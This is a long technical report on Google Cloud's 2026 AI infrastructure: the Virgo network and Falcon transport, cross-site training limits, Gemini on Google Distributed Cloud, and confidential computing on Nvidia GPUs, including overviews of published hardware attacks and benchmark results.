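Google published three performance figures for Virgo, all of them for TPUs. Siman-Tov and Singh say that the network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips with up to 47 petabits a second of bandwidth, that each of those chips gets up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation, and that delay is 40% lower for TPUs. Other Google posts that day did not specify that the figures were for TPUs. Vahdat and Lohmeyer credited Virgo with "4x the bandwidth of previous generations", and Enns wrote of 134,000 "chips", so readers could easily apply the numbers to A5X by mistake.

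The 47 petabits per second is bisection bandwidth, the traffic that can cross between the two halves of a network. If 80,000 GPUs use their network cards at full speed, the 40,000 in each half can each send 1.6 terabits per second to the other half, for a total of 64 petabits per second in one direction or 128 in both. A non-blocking network for a full A5X site would therefore need more than the 47 petabits per second Google has announced for its TPUs. Google gave no bandwidth figure for GPUs in April.

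The fourfold gain happens to match the increase in network bandwidth per GPU from A4X to A5X, but the increase from A4X Max is twofold. Both ratios are based on the bandwidth of Nvidia's network cards, and customers benefit only if the switches can handle it.

Google measured the 40% reduction in delay on an unloaded network, one carrying almost no other traffic. Data should arrive sooner because it has fewer layers to cross. But bursts of traffic in a training job cause queues, and a measurement on an idle network captures little of the delay they add.

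### Falcon

Fast switches still need a transport protocol, the rules that set how fast network cards send data, how they detect missing data, and what they resend. Google designed one called Falcon and opened it to the industry in October 2023 (Lenoski and Dukkipati, 2023, *Google opens Falcon, a reliable low-latency hardware transport, to the ecosystem*). Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues (2025) give the full technical account in *Falcon*.

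The usual protocol for RDMA on Ethernet is RoCE. It grew out of InfiniBand, a network that almost never loses packets, the small units of data that networks carry. With RoCE's original recovery method, if packet 5 of 100 is lost, the sender resends everything from packet 5 onward. Newer cards can resend just the missing packet, but only for some operations. Many operators therefore avoid losses by having switches signal senders to pause, a feature that is difficult to run well.

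Falcon is designed for networks where some packets get lost or arrive out of order. It runs in the network card's hardware and combines three techniques.

**Measuring delay.** The sender records when a packet leaves (*t*₁) and when the acknowledgment comes back (*t*₄). The receiver records when the packet arrives (*t*₂) and when it sends the acknowledgment (*t*₃). The time spent in the network is (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂). If the sender's clock reads 0 and then 60 microseconds, and the receiver's reads 1,000 and then 1,010, the delay is 60 − 10 = 50 microseconds. The clocks don't have to be synchronized, because each subtraction uses only one of them. A rising delay means queues are forming, so Falcon lowers its limit on the amount of data in flight. It also sets a limit based on how full the receiving card's buffer is, and applies the lower of the two.

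Falcon divides each connection into flows so that its packets can take several paths. It gives each flow a different label. Switches choose a route partly from the label, so the flows tend to take different routes. Falcon tracks congestion on each flow and sends the next packet on the one with the most room.

Each acknowledgment shows which of up to 128 packets have arrived. The sender waits long enough to tell a lost packet from a late one, then resends only the lost packets. Meanwhile, the receiving card stores the packets that follow a missing one and puts them back in order.

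The rules for setting the sending rate are in software on the card, so Google can change them without making new hardware.

Singhvi and colleagues tested Falcon on 32 machines against Nvidia's ConnectX-7, a card two generations older than the one in A5X. They set both to 200 gigabits a second and made a switch drop up to 1% of packets at random. Falcon's useful throughput stayed steady, while RoCE's fell by a factor of up to 3.4. When five machines sent to one receiver over up to 5,000 connections, Falcon completed operations up to eight times faster, and RoCE lost 13% of the bandwidth.

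The benefit to AI training looked smaller. In a simulation of 64 machines, using several paths cut communication time by up to 30% but total running time by at most 5%, because the machines spent most of their time computing.

Google's engineers ran these tests themselves, and RoCE was not made for random packet loss. They write that RoCE suits dedicated networks between AI chips. Virgo is such a network, so A5X's gains from Falcon's ideas may be smaller than the largest ratios in the tests.

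It is also unclear how much of the Falcon protocol A5X uses. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote that Google and Nvidia were developing the protocol together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and that A5X would "implement a variety of innovative concepts from Falcon". They did not list the concepts or say that A5X would run Falcon itself. Singhvi and colleagues had already extended their hardware design to 800 gigabits a second, the speed of each ConnectX-9 card in A5X, but their published measurements are from Intel-based cards running at 200 gigabits a second.

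### Can one training run span several sites?

Google spreads AI work over several campuses mainly because the electricity available at any one site is limited. Koley and Singh explain that demand for AI computing often exceeds what one facility can house and power, and that data is far easier to move than electricity. So Google builds where it can get power and connects the sites with fiber.

Distance adds a delay that no equipment can remove. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond between sites 100 kilometers apart and at least ten between sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Singhvi and colleagues put a typical round trip within a cluster at 50 microseconds, 1/200 of the minimum for 1,000 kilometers.

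This rules out splitting individual layers of a model between distant sites. If each of the 120 exchanges in one pass of a 60-layer mixture-of-experts model had to travel 1,000 kilometers, the pass would take 0.6 seconds longer, even with unlimited bandwidth.

Data parallelism, with a complete copy of the model at each site, is more practical because the sites only have to combine their corrections once per step, and a ten-millisecond delay matters little in a step that lasts seconds. The difficulty is the amount of data. Even after adding up the corrections from its own GPUs, each site training a 10-trillion-parameter model has 10 trillion corrections to send, or 20 terabytes at two bytes each. Training on 100 trillion tokens in a month, with 100 million tokens per step, would take a million steps of about 2.6 seconds each. Two sites would need 1.6 seconds per step to swap their corrections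 over a link of 100 terabits per second, and 50 seconds over one of 3.2 terabits per second, the largest single connection that Google sells for bringing customers' data into its cloud.

Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the first corrections while the GPUs are still calculating the rest. That could make the 100-terabit case workable, but not the 3.2-terabit one. Google has not published the bandwidth between its A5X sites.

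Adding GPUs makes the problem worse. If the same job ran on all 960,000 GPUs with perfect efficiency, it would finish in half a day instead of a month. Each step would last 43 milliseconds, and each GPU would process only about 100 tokens before it had to stop and exchange corrections. Moving twenty terabytes in each step would require a link of 3,700 terabits a second. Putting more tokens in each step would ease this, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve the model little. A single run on 960,000 GPUs would make sense only for a far larger model or a different training method.

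Low-communication training is one such method. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites merge their changes and continue from the merged model. If they merge every 500 steps, the average traffic in the two-site example falls from about 60 terabits a second to about 0.12. The sites also no longer have to wait for one another at every step. But the copies drift apart between merges, and the merged model can turn out worse than one synchronized at every step. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2023 under the name DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips, communicating 500 times less often than in ordinary synchronized training, produced a model about as good, but the largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters. A follow-up in 2025 extended the tests to 10 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size of the model in the example.

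Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one data center, using synchronous data-parallel training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, according to its 2025 technical report. This is good evidence that the method works for commercial models, though at a much smaller scale than 960,000 chips and without any Nvidia GPUs.

The software Google cites in its largest claims is also for TPUs. Google's Pathways system lets one program direct chips in many pods, and JAX is the programming library Google uses with it. Koley and Singh say that with both, up to a million TPU 8t chips can work as one logical cluster with "near-linear scaling", meaning that doubling the chips nearly doubles the speed, but they give no measurements. For A5X, Google and Nvidia named no software in April that would coordinate GPUs at different sites. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote of joining a million TPUs "into a training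 cluster", but said only that Virgo supported 960,000 GPUs across sites. Nvidia used the word "cluster" but did not claim that anyone could train a single model on all the GPUs.

### Inference splits easily

Serving a finished model is much easier to spread across sites. A single Vera Rubin rack can run even the 10-trillion-parameter model, so racks serving different users exchange almost no data, and twelve sites can run as separate services. Users would hardly notice an extra ten milliseconds of network delay.

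The operator needs a way to send each request to a suitable site. In April, Enns announced a preview of this for Google's Inference Gateway, which can route requests to different regions, shift them away from a region that fails, and use spare chips elsewhere. By September, Google had published instructions for putting GPUs and TPUs around the world behind a single entry point. Barrett and Bartoletti (2026) report in *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* that the gateway added less than 1% overhead in Google's tests.

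The main complication is the KV cache. If a user's next message goes to a different site, the GPUs there have to rebuild the cache or fetch it. Google's setup therefore has a second router, llm-d, which assigns work based partly on what each server has in memory.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and a separate training process uses the scores to adjust the model. The attempts are inference, so distant sites can run them as long as they regularly receive the updated model. A four-bit copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model is about 5.6 terabytes, which a 3.2-terabit-per-second link can deliver in 14 seconds. If the sites need a new copy every ten minutes, the link is idle most of the time.

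## April 2026: Gemini in customers' own data centers

The second part of the April announcement was a product for running Gemini in customers' own data centers. Unlike A5X, it is for organizations that can't send their data to Google or have decided not to. When Nvidia and Google first announced it in 2025, Nvidia gave patient records, financial transactions and classified government information as examples of the data involved.

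Intelligence agencies keep classified files on networks with no link to the internet, so they cannot use an ordinary cloud for them. Banks and hospitals usually have more choice than the sellers suggest. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital use a cloud company that signs a contract to protect the records. GDPR, the EU's data protection law, mostly limits how organizations use personal data and send it outside the EU. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) wrongly claims that under these laws data "cannot leave the safety of the building". Still, a compliance department may find it easier to keep data in the building than to show a regulator that it is safe elsewhere. Factories can have a practical reason to keep data on site, since their cameras and sensors may produce more than an internet line can carry. According to IT Brief, operators of essential services also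 want less exposure to geopolitical risk.

*Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) pointed out that until 2025 these customers could use only open models and usually had to put the hardware and software together themselves.

### What Google installs

Google Distributed Cloud is a small copy of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's building. It ranges from one server to hundreds of racks and includes virtual machines, storage and AI services. Google offers Gemini on two versions of it.

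The air-gapped version has no connection to Google or the internet. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, Google supplies the hardware as full racks or rugged portable machines for field use, and people inside the customer's secure perimeter run it. The US government has authorized the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

The connected version also keeps data on the customer's local network, but Google manages the software over the internet. To run Gemini on it, the customer buys and maintains a server that Google has certified, and Google supplies the rest (Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*). Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specify one Dell server and its components, including the heatsinks. After buying it, the customer gives Google the serial details, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Programs on the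 local network can then send prompts to the server much as they would to Google's cloud.

Some customers have neither a suitable room nor the staff to run Gemini themselves. Cirrascale (2026), a small cloud company in San Diego, said on the day of the Next announcements that it would host Gemini for them on Google Distributed Cloud in its own data centers.

### From the first announcement to December 2026

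| Date | Air-gapped version | Connected version |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Google describes Gemini as available | Google promises a preview on Blackwell in the third quarter |
| August 27 to September 3, 2025 | General availability | Public preview; the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 Flash on older H200 GPUs |
| April 22, 2026 | Already supports Gemini | "Latest Gemini Flash models" in preview on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra |
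| May 2026 | | Gemini 3.0 in preview on a newer Dell server |
| October 30, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Blackwell Ultra servers generally available; Gemini search tool in preview | |

Google released Gemini for air-gapped customers in August 2025, but connected customers got only a preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025), Google Cloud warned that installing a model in the preview might intermittently fail and that some access keys expired after 14 days.

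The preview also lacked the Blackwell chips Google had promised in 2025. The machine in Google Cloud's documentation is a Dell XE9680 with eight H200s, which are from the previous generation. So when Nvidia and Google announced Gemini on Blackwell in April 2026, connected customers were getting a preview of something Google had first promised them a year earlier. Dell has a similar record. In 2025 it said Gemini would reach its XE9780 server, which has Blackwell GPUs, in the second half of that year. In 2026 it said Gemini 3 Flash would reach the XE9780 with Blackwell Ultra in the second half of 2026. Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* listed that combination as in preview in May.

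Both Blackwell options, HGX B200 and its Blackwell Ultra successor HGX B300, are eight-GPU servers like Google's A4. The B300 server has roughly twice the GPU memory of the H200 server, so it can hold a larger model or handle more simultaneous conversations. A single server can run the models Google offers these customers, so none of them needs a 72-GPU rack.

In April, Google also added a gateway that sends each request to a suitable model and logs it for auditors, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). The main new feature in the October update, which was for the air-gapped version, was a search tool that finds relevant documents, recordings and videos inside the perimeter and has Gemini answer from them (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). Google had announced a similar tool in April 2025, with a preview due that summer.

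At the start of December 2026, air-gapped customers could get Gemini on Blackwell Ultra as a finished product, but Google's latest published status for the connected version was still "preview".

The on-premises models are also older than the ones in Google's cloud. Google brought Gemini 4 Argon to its public cloud (Morange, *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*) in the same month that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available to air-gapped customers. Gemini 4 Neon followed in November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Every on-premises release that Google has named in full is from Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models. Shirodkar had advertised Gemini's ability to read a million tokens at once, but the documentation for the connected preview lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k", which presumably means a limit of 128,000 tokens.

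### Moving Gemini to Nvidia chips

Google built Gemini for its own TPUs, but on-premises customers want servers from ordinary manufacturers that supply spare parts and repairs. Most of these manufacturers build their AI servers around Nvidia GPUs. Shirodkar said customers could buy the Blackwell machines through Google or from their usual suppliers.

The model's parameters are numbers, so they can move to any chip with enough memory, but the program that uses them is harder to move. Google writes its models with JAX, and a compiler called OpenXLA turns JAX code into instructions for a particular TPU or GPU. NVIDIA describes joint work with Google on both tools as part of serving Gemini on NVIDIA GPUs.

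Engineers usually write the code for the slowest steps, such as attention, by hand for each kind of chip instead of leaving it to a compiler. They also have to divide the model across eight GPUs instead of a group of TPUs, and check that small differences in rounding haven't made its answers worse. The companies have said little about how much of this work Gemini needed, and their announcements don't compare its speed on GPUs and TPUs.

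### What each side wants to hide

The customer wants to keep its prompts private from Google, and Google wants to prevent the customer from copying Gemini's weights, which are the model's parameters. Anyone who had the weights could run Gemini without paying or retrain it to ignore its safety rules. In a public cloud, Google keeps the weights in its own buildings, but here the customer has the machine. Each of the larger drives in the certified server holds 15 terabytes, more than enough to store a model with several trillion parameters.

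Google runs Gemini inside confidential virtual machines to hide both the weights and the prompts from whoever administers the server. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, attestation then confirms that the machine is running the approved software.

In the connected version, this check continues as a regular signal, or heartbeat, between the server and Google over the internet. If the signal fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A hospital that loses its internet connection for an afternoon therefore also loses Gemini, even though the server is on site. The service would presumably also stop if Google deliberately ended the heartbeat.

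An air-gapped site can't send a heartbeat, so Google has to protect the weights there by other means. Supplying the hardware itself probably helps.

NVIDIA said in April that the protection covers prompts and the data used for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples. The connected version's documentation describes only two functions, for sending prompts and listing the available models. Shirodkar had suggested that customers skip fine-tuning and add relevant documents to each prompt instead.

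### Who uses it

Google named five early customers in August 2025, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud*. Three are Singaporean government bodies: CSIT, which develops technology for national security; GovTech, which builds digital services; and HTX, which equips the police and other public safety agencies. The other two are KDDI, a Japanese telecom company, and Liquid C2, an African cloud and security business.

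Their statements mostly describe plans. HTX said it would use Google Distributed Cloud to give its staff a secure AI platform and a single search tool. KDDI expected Gemini to help meet Japanese rules on where data is kept. KDDI is a partner as well as a customer, since Google Cloud (2025) lists it among the regional partners that help deliver Google's sovereign products.

In April 2026, Junhee Lee, chief executive of the Samsung group's IT services company, Samsung SDS, said that running Gemini locally had "significantly improved" manufacturing. Lee said it did this by analyzing sensor data to predict equipment failures and check quality. The company gave no figures.

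Germany's three intelligence agencies plan to exchange classified documents over an air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Germany's Intelligence Agencies Plan Google Cloud for Classified Files* (2026), which cites the broadcasters NDR and WDR. The plan is probably the most striking sign of trust in the platform so far, but the article doesn't mention Gemini.

### Does a closed American model leave the customer in control?

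Google markets this as digital sovereignty, meaning that an organization or country controls its own data and computing. Critics object that a customer running Gemini in its own data center controls the data but not the model. The customer can't inspect the weights, change them or take them to another supplier, and it depends on Google for every improvement. Google must also obey US law, including any future limits on exports. Techzine's *Sovereignty is Google Cloud’s priority, but the debate is not over* found the debate unsettled in 2025, even after Google had recruited European partners.

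Google replies that customers can choose how much control they need. It says it cannot remotely shut down an air-gapped system, the strictest option. The German agencies' sources said that the data would stay in Germany and that Google couldn't view it. For less secret work, Google offers Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate copy of its cloud that local companies run in their own country. It is available in France through S3NS and in preview in Germany.

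At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Google said it would bring Gemini to Dedicated too. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the local operator can keep Dedicated running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates. Google gave no launch date and warned partners not to promise that existing security approvals in countries such as France would cover Gemini.

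These answers deal well with spying and sudden shutdowns, at least for air-gapped customers, but do less about long-term dependence. An isolated system keeps working after a political break, but its model becomes outdated and its security fixes stop. The connected version barely answers the objection, because it can run for only half an hour without Google. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, seems to accept the trade-off. Asked about relying on an American company, it said it still prioritizes European options for resilience but needs modern technology for its work.

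### The open-weight alternative

An organization that downloads an open-weight model can keep it permanently, retrain it, move it to other hardware and run it without asking permission. In June 2026 Palantir, which sells data software to governments, began offering US agencies Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that the agencies train the models on their data and own the resulting weights.

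Google also releases free open-weight models, called Gemma, which its competitors can sell. Amazon put three Gemma 4 models on its European Sovereign Cloud in September and processes every request to them in Germany, according to *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026). The largest has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a single GPU in a G4 machine. A customer can therefore run a model of this size on its own premises without an eight-GPU server, a heartbeat signal or a visit from Google.

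Gemini's advantages over an open model are its abilities and the work Google does for the customer. With an open model, the customer's own engineers have to choose the software, keep it secure and replace the model when a better one comes out. On-premises customers get an older version than the newest Gemini in the public cloud, so the comparison with an open model should use that older version.

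Dell says Gemini on premises has a flat license fee per server instead of a charge per token. This favors customers who use their servers heavily, though Dell doesn't publish the price. An open model may have no license fee, but customers still have to pay for hardware and engineers.

The air-gapped version also runs Gemma and models from the French company Mistral, and Google designed its gateway to choose a model for each request based on cost, speed and accuracy. An agency could handle routine work with an open model it has trained itself and save Gemini for harder questions.

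## April to December 2026: confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

The third part of the April announcement was Confidential G4, a version of Google's G4 virtual machine that is meant to hide a customer's work from everyone else, including Google. Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and on its way across networks, but a program has to decrypt data before the processor can calculate with it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what is normally readable in a server's memory while a language model runs: the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the model's weights. Anyone who controls the hypervisor or the host's operating system, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder, can copy them.

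Google has sold confidential VMs since 2020, but at first they protected only work on the CPU. Nvidia's Hopper chips were the first GPUs with a confidential mode, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). In July 2025, Google made confidential VMs with a single H100, a Hopper GPU, generally available. Gemini's on-premises version uses the same kind of protection to hide Google's weights from the customer.

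### A confidential session, step by step

Nvidia has published only overviews of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by monitoring an H100 and reading Nvidia's patents and open-source drivers. Blackwell GPUs follow the same broad sequence. Suppose a hospital wants to run its own model on patient records:

1. The hospital starts a confidential VM. The server's CPU creates a key for that VM, and a circuit in the CPU encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory. The hypervisor doesn't have the key, so it sees only scrambled data.
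2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It sets aside a protected region of its own memory and turns on a firewall that keeps the host out of that region and away from most of the GPU's controls.
3. The driver inside the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 of them on an H100.
4. The GPU proves its identity through attestation. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU uses a key derived from it to sign a report on its firmware and settings. A program in the VM checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia, that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificates, and that the measurements match Nvidia's published values. The VM produces a similar report about itself.
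5. The hospital's key server, which is somewhere else, checks the reports. Only then does it send the VM the keys to the model and the records, which have been encrypted until now.
6. To use the GPU, the VM encrypts the data again and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results return the same way. A counter changes with every transfer, so an attacker can't pass off an old message as a new one.

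The fifth step enforces the others. An operator could start an unprotected machine and claim that it was confidential, but the machine would never receive the keys without a valid report.

The hospital's patients or staff may also want to check the machine themselves. Google released open-source tools for this in June 2026, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes them. An app on the user's device checks the attestation, then encrypts each prompt so that only the approved server can read it.

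### What stays exposed

Confidential computing does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off or cutting its network connection. Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it is safe. For example, the hardware won't stop the hospital's own program from writing prompts to an unencrypted log.

Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and its driver encrypted the contents of commands but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the state of those commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The time some transfers took also gave a hint of their size. The firewall had small gaps too. Of the roughly 4.2 million positions the researchers read in the GPU's control space, 1,042 still returned a value in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do. The researchers reported their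 findings to the company.

Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted, and Nvidia protects it by blocking access to that memory. On an H100, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires, which would probably destroy the chip. The GPU in G4 has GDDR7 memory in separate chips on the circuit board, so its data should be easier to intercept unless Nvidia encrypts it.

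G4's CPU protection is weaker than that of Google's confidential H100 machine, which uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). G4 uses the basic version of AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). When Google Cloud introduced a later version, SEV-SNP, it explained that this version adds protection against a hypervisor that replays old memory contents or secretly remaps addresses, and that its attestation is rooted in hardware. For basic SEV, Google Cloud offers attestation only at startup, through its vTPM, a software version of a security chip. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the vTPM as managed by Google.

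A G4 customer therefore relies partly on Google's signature for evidence that Google can't read the machine. The GPU's report avoids this problem because Nvidia's hardware signs it. But the VM handles all the data before the GPU does, so a break in the VM's protection exposes the prompts and weights even if the GPU's copy stays protected.

### From preview to general availability

NVIDIA announced the preview of Confidential G4 on April 22 and called it "the first confidential computing offering of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in the cloud". Google already rented out confidential Hopper GPUs, and the new machine has a single workstation-class Blackwell chip, not one of the larger B200s or B300s. The announcement came almost eight weeks before June 16, the preview date in Google Cloud's release notes, though selected customers may have had access before then.

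The same notes date general availability to August 7. Nvidia and Google announced it on October 21, together with news about A5X, so readers could easily have thought the product was new. ServerNews named three users. Vertebrae uses the machines for private conversations, Polaris Cloud for AI agents whose work can be verified, and Confidential Core AI for corporate AI that follows set policies.

Vertebrae's product processes workplace discussions. Its chief executive, Andy Qin, said in June that the company needed "hardware-signed attestation" for both the CPU and the GPU. Based on Google's description of SEV, only the GPU's attestation report is clearly hardware-signed.

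In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, from its own data centers to Google Cloud. The Google Cloud deployment runs on Blackwell GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX, a different system from Confidential G4. NVIDIA says the GPUs run models that Apple and Google built with technology behind Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can verify the service's privacy commitments. Most cloud customers have to trust the host software, but Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source host software for this deployment that anyone can inspect.

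### What customers can rent

Confidential G4 comes in one size, g4-standard-48, with one GPU instead of up to eight. Its 96 gigabytes of GPU memory are enough for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that takes up about 63 gigabytes. Google doesn't support clusters of confidential GPU machines, so customers can't get around the limit by connecting several.

Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed these and other restrictions in August 2026:

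- Customers have to create a new VM, since they can't convert an existing one.
- Google can't move a running Confidential G4 machine to another server during maintenance, as it can with some CPU-only confidential VMs.
- Network connections may be slower than on an ordinary VM.
- Hyperdisk Extreme, Google's fastest type of disk, isn't available.

Google listed Confidential G4 in 36 zones across 19 regions of Asia, Europe and the United States, compared with three zones for the confidential H100 machine. None of the Confidential G4 zones were in Japan, Australia, South America, Africa or the Middle East. Customers can pay for Confidential G4 on demand or reserve capacity. For the H100 machine, Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists only Spot machines and flex-start, which makes customers wait until chips are available.

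### The cost in speed

Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact". Three groups measured the impact in 2026, and their results range from no loss to a loss of more than a third of a machine's output.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, tested Google's own confidential H100 machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala used the same GPU model as G4 and the much faster B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai used the B200. Phala and Confidential.ai have a commercial interest in the technology.

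| GPU | Workload | Output lost in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | About 10% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | About 26% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | 1% | Yin and Wang |
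| B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | About 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, tuned | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report their two losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed. The losses in the table are relative to the normal speed, as in the other groups' results. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive in those two tests.

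Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. When Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300 without involving the CPU, confidential mode added 0.12% to the time. Nearly all the slowdown on a single GPU comes from the encrypted path between the VM and the GPU, where each message adds a fixed delay, however small the message is.

Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In their test, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands once and having the GPU replay it.

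Serving software normally saves time by copying out the previous round's results and preparing the next round while the GPU works on the current round of tokens. In confidential mode these copies have to wait for one another, which causes another loss because the GPU sits idle. When Yin and Wang turned this feature off with one setting, the B300's loss in a similar test fell from 21% to 9%.

A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner but waits just as long for each message, so it loses a larger share of its time. This explains why the B300 lost more than the RTX PRO 6000 on the same model. The 10% figure is the closest published guide for Confidential G4, although Yin and Wang used a server with Intel CPUs rather than the AMD CPUs in Google's, and most of their results come from single runs.

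Loading a model can also take much longer. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto the RTX PRO 6000 with standard software, and under nine seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang wrote for confidential mode. The delay would matter to a customer who starts machines only when demand rises. Nvidia's promise of no compromise on performance is realistic for well-tuned software, but a customer who switches on confidential mode without tuning its software could need substantially more GPUs for the same work.

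### Protecting a whole rack

In October, Google and Nvidia also said Google would be among the first cloud companies to offer confidential computing at rack scale, on bare-metal machines such as the 72-GPU A4X Max. ServerNews and Компьютерное Обозрение both reported this as a future offering, without a date.

With one GPU, there is only one path to encrypt and one GPU report to check. In a rack, the hardware also has to encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on four linked B200s, this reduced the bandwidth of large group exchanges by about 10% and raised the delay for a very small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

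That delay adds up in mixture-of-experts models. If each of the 120 exchanges in one pass of a 60-layer model took an extra 10.8 microseconds, every round of tokens would take 1.3 milliseconds longer. Confidential mode also disables multicast, in which an NVLink switch delivers one message to many GPUs at once. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by dividing the model so that its GPUs communicate less. They can do less of this in training, where Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10% to 13% loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs.

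The cloud company runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches between the GPUs and decides which GPUs can reach each other. Yin and Wang found that a customer on an eight-GPU B300 server could verify each GPU and see that the links were healthy, but couldn't verify Fabric Manager or the routes it had programmed. They suggest running Fabric Manager in its own protected VM and signing the routes.

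In their experiments, two customers with two GPUs each could share the server without seeing each other's chips, and data moved between a customer's GPUs at 510 gigabytes a second. But the technology is new, and a bug in the host software kept Yin and Wang from completing their test of all eight GPUs together, compared with the 72 in an A4X Max rack.

Renting a whole rack to one customer removes some of the difficulty, because no other customer shares the links. Bare metal adds a different problem, since a confidential VM protects its memory from a hypervisor, and A4X Max has neither VMs nor a hypervisor. The operator still controls other things, such as the machine's startup firmware and the building that houses it. Every machine on Google's August list of confidential VMs had an AMD or Intel CPU, while A4X Max uses Nvidia's Arm-based Grace. Google and Nvidia will need another way to protect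 the CPU side, and neither report of the October announcement describes one.

### Attacks through the memory slots

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU half of confidential computing. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area like a confidential VM.) A related attack, Battering RAM, came out the same year. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require someone to open the server and insert a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. A technician in the data center might be able to do this, but a remote hacker can't.

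Both attacks exploit a shortcut in how current server CPUs encrypt memory. If a VM writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. TEE.fail records this traffic and uses the repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory location, which lets the attacker bypass the CPU's access rules.

The most damaging secrets are the keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine confidential one, and the hospital's key server would send that machine the keys to the patient records. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the VM has also undermined the Nvidia GPU's protection, even though the attack doesn't touch the GPU.

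AMD and Intel replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Their position is defensible, since strong defenses against a person with tools and time are expensive. An older Intel technology resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic, because a fix would require changing the encryption circuit inside the CPU.

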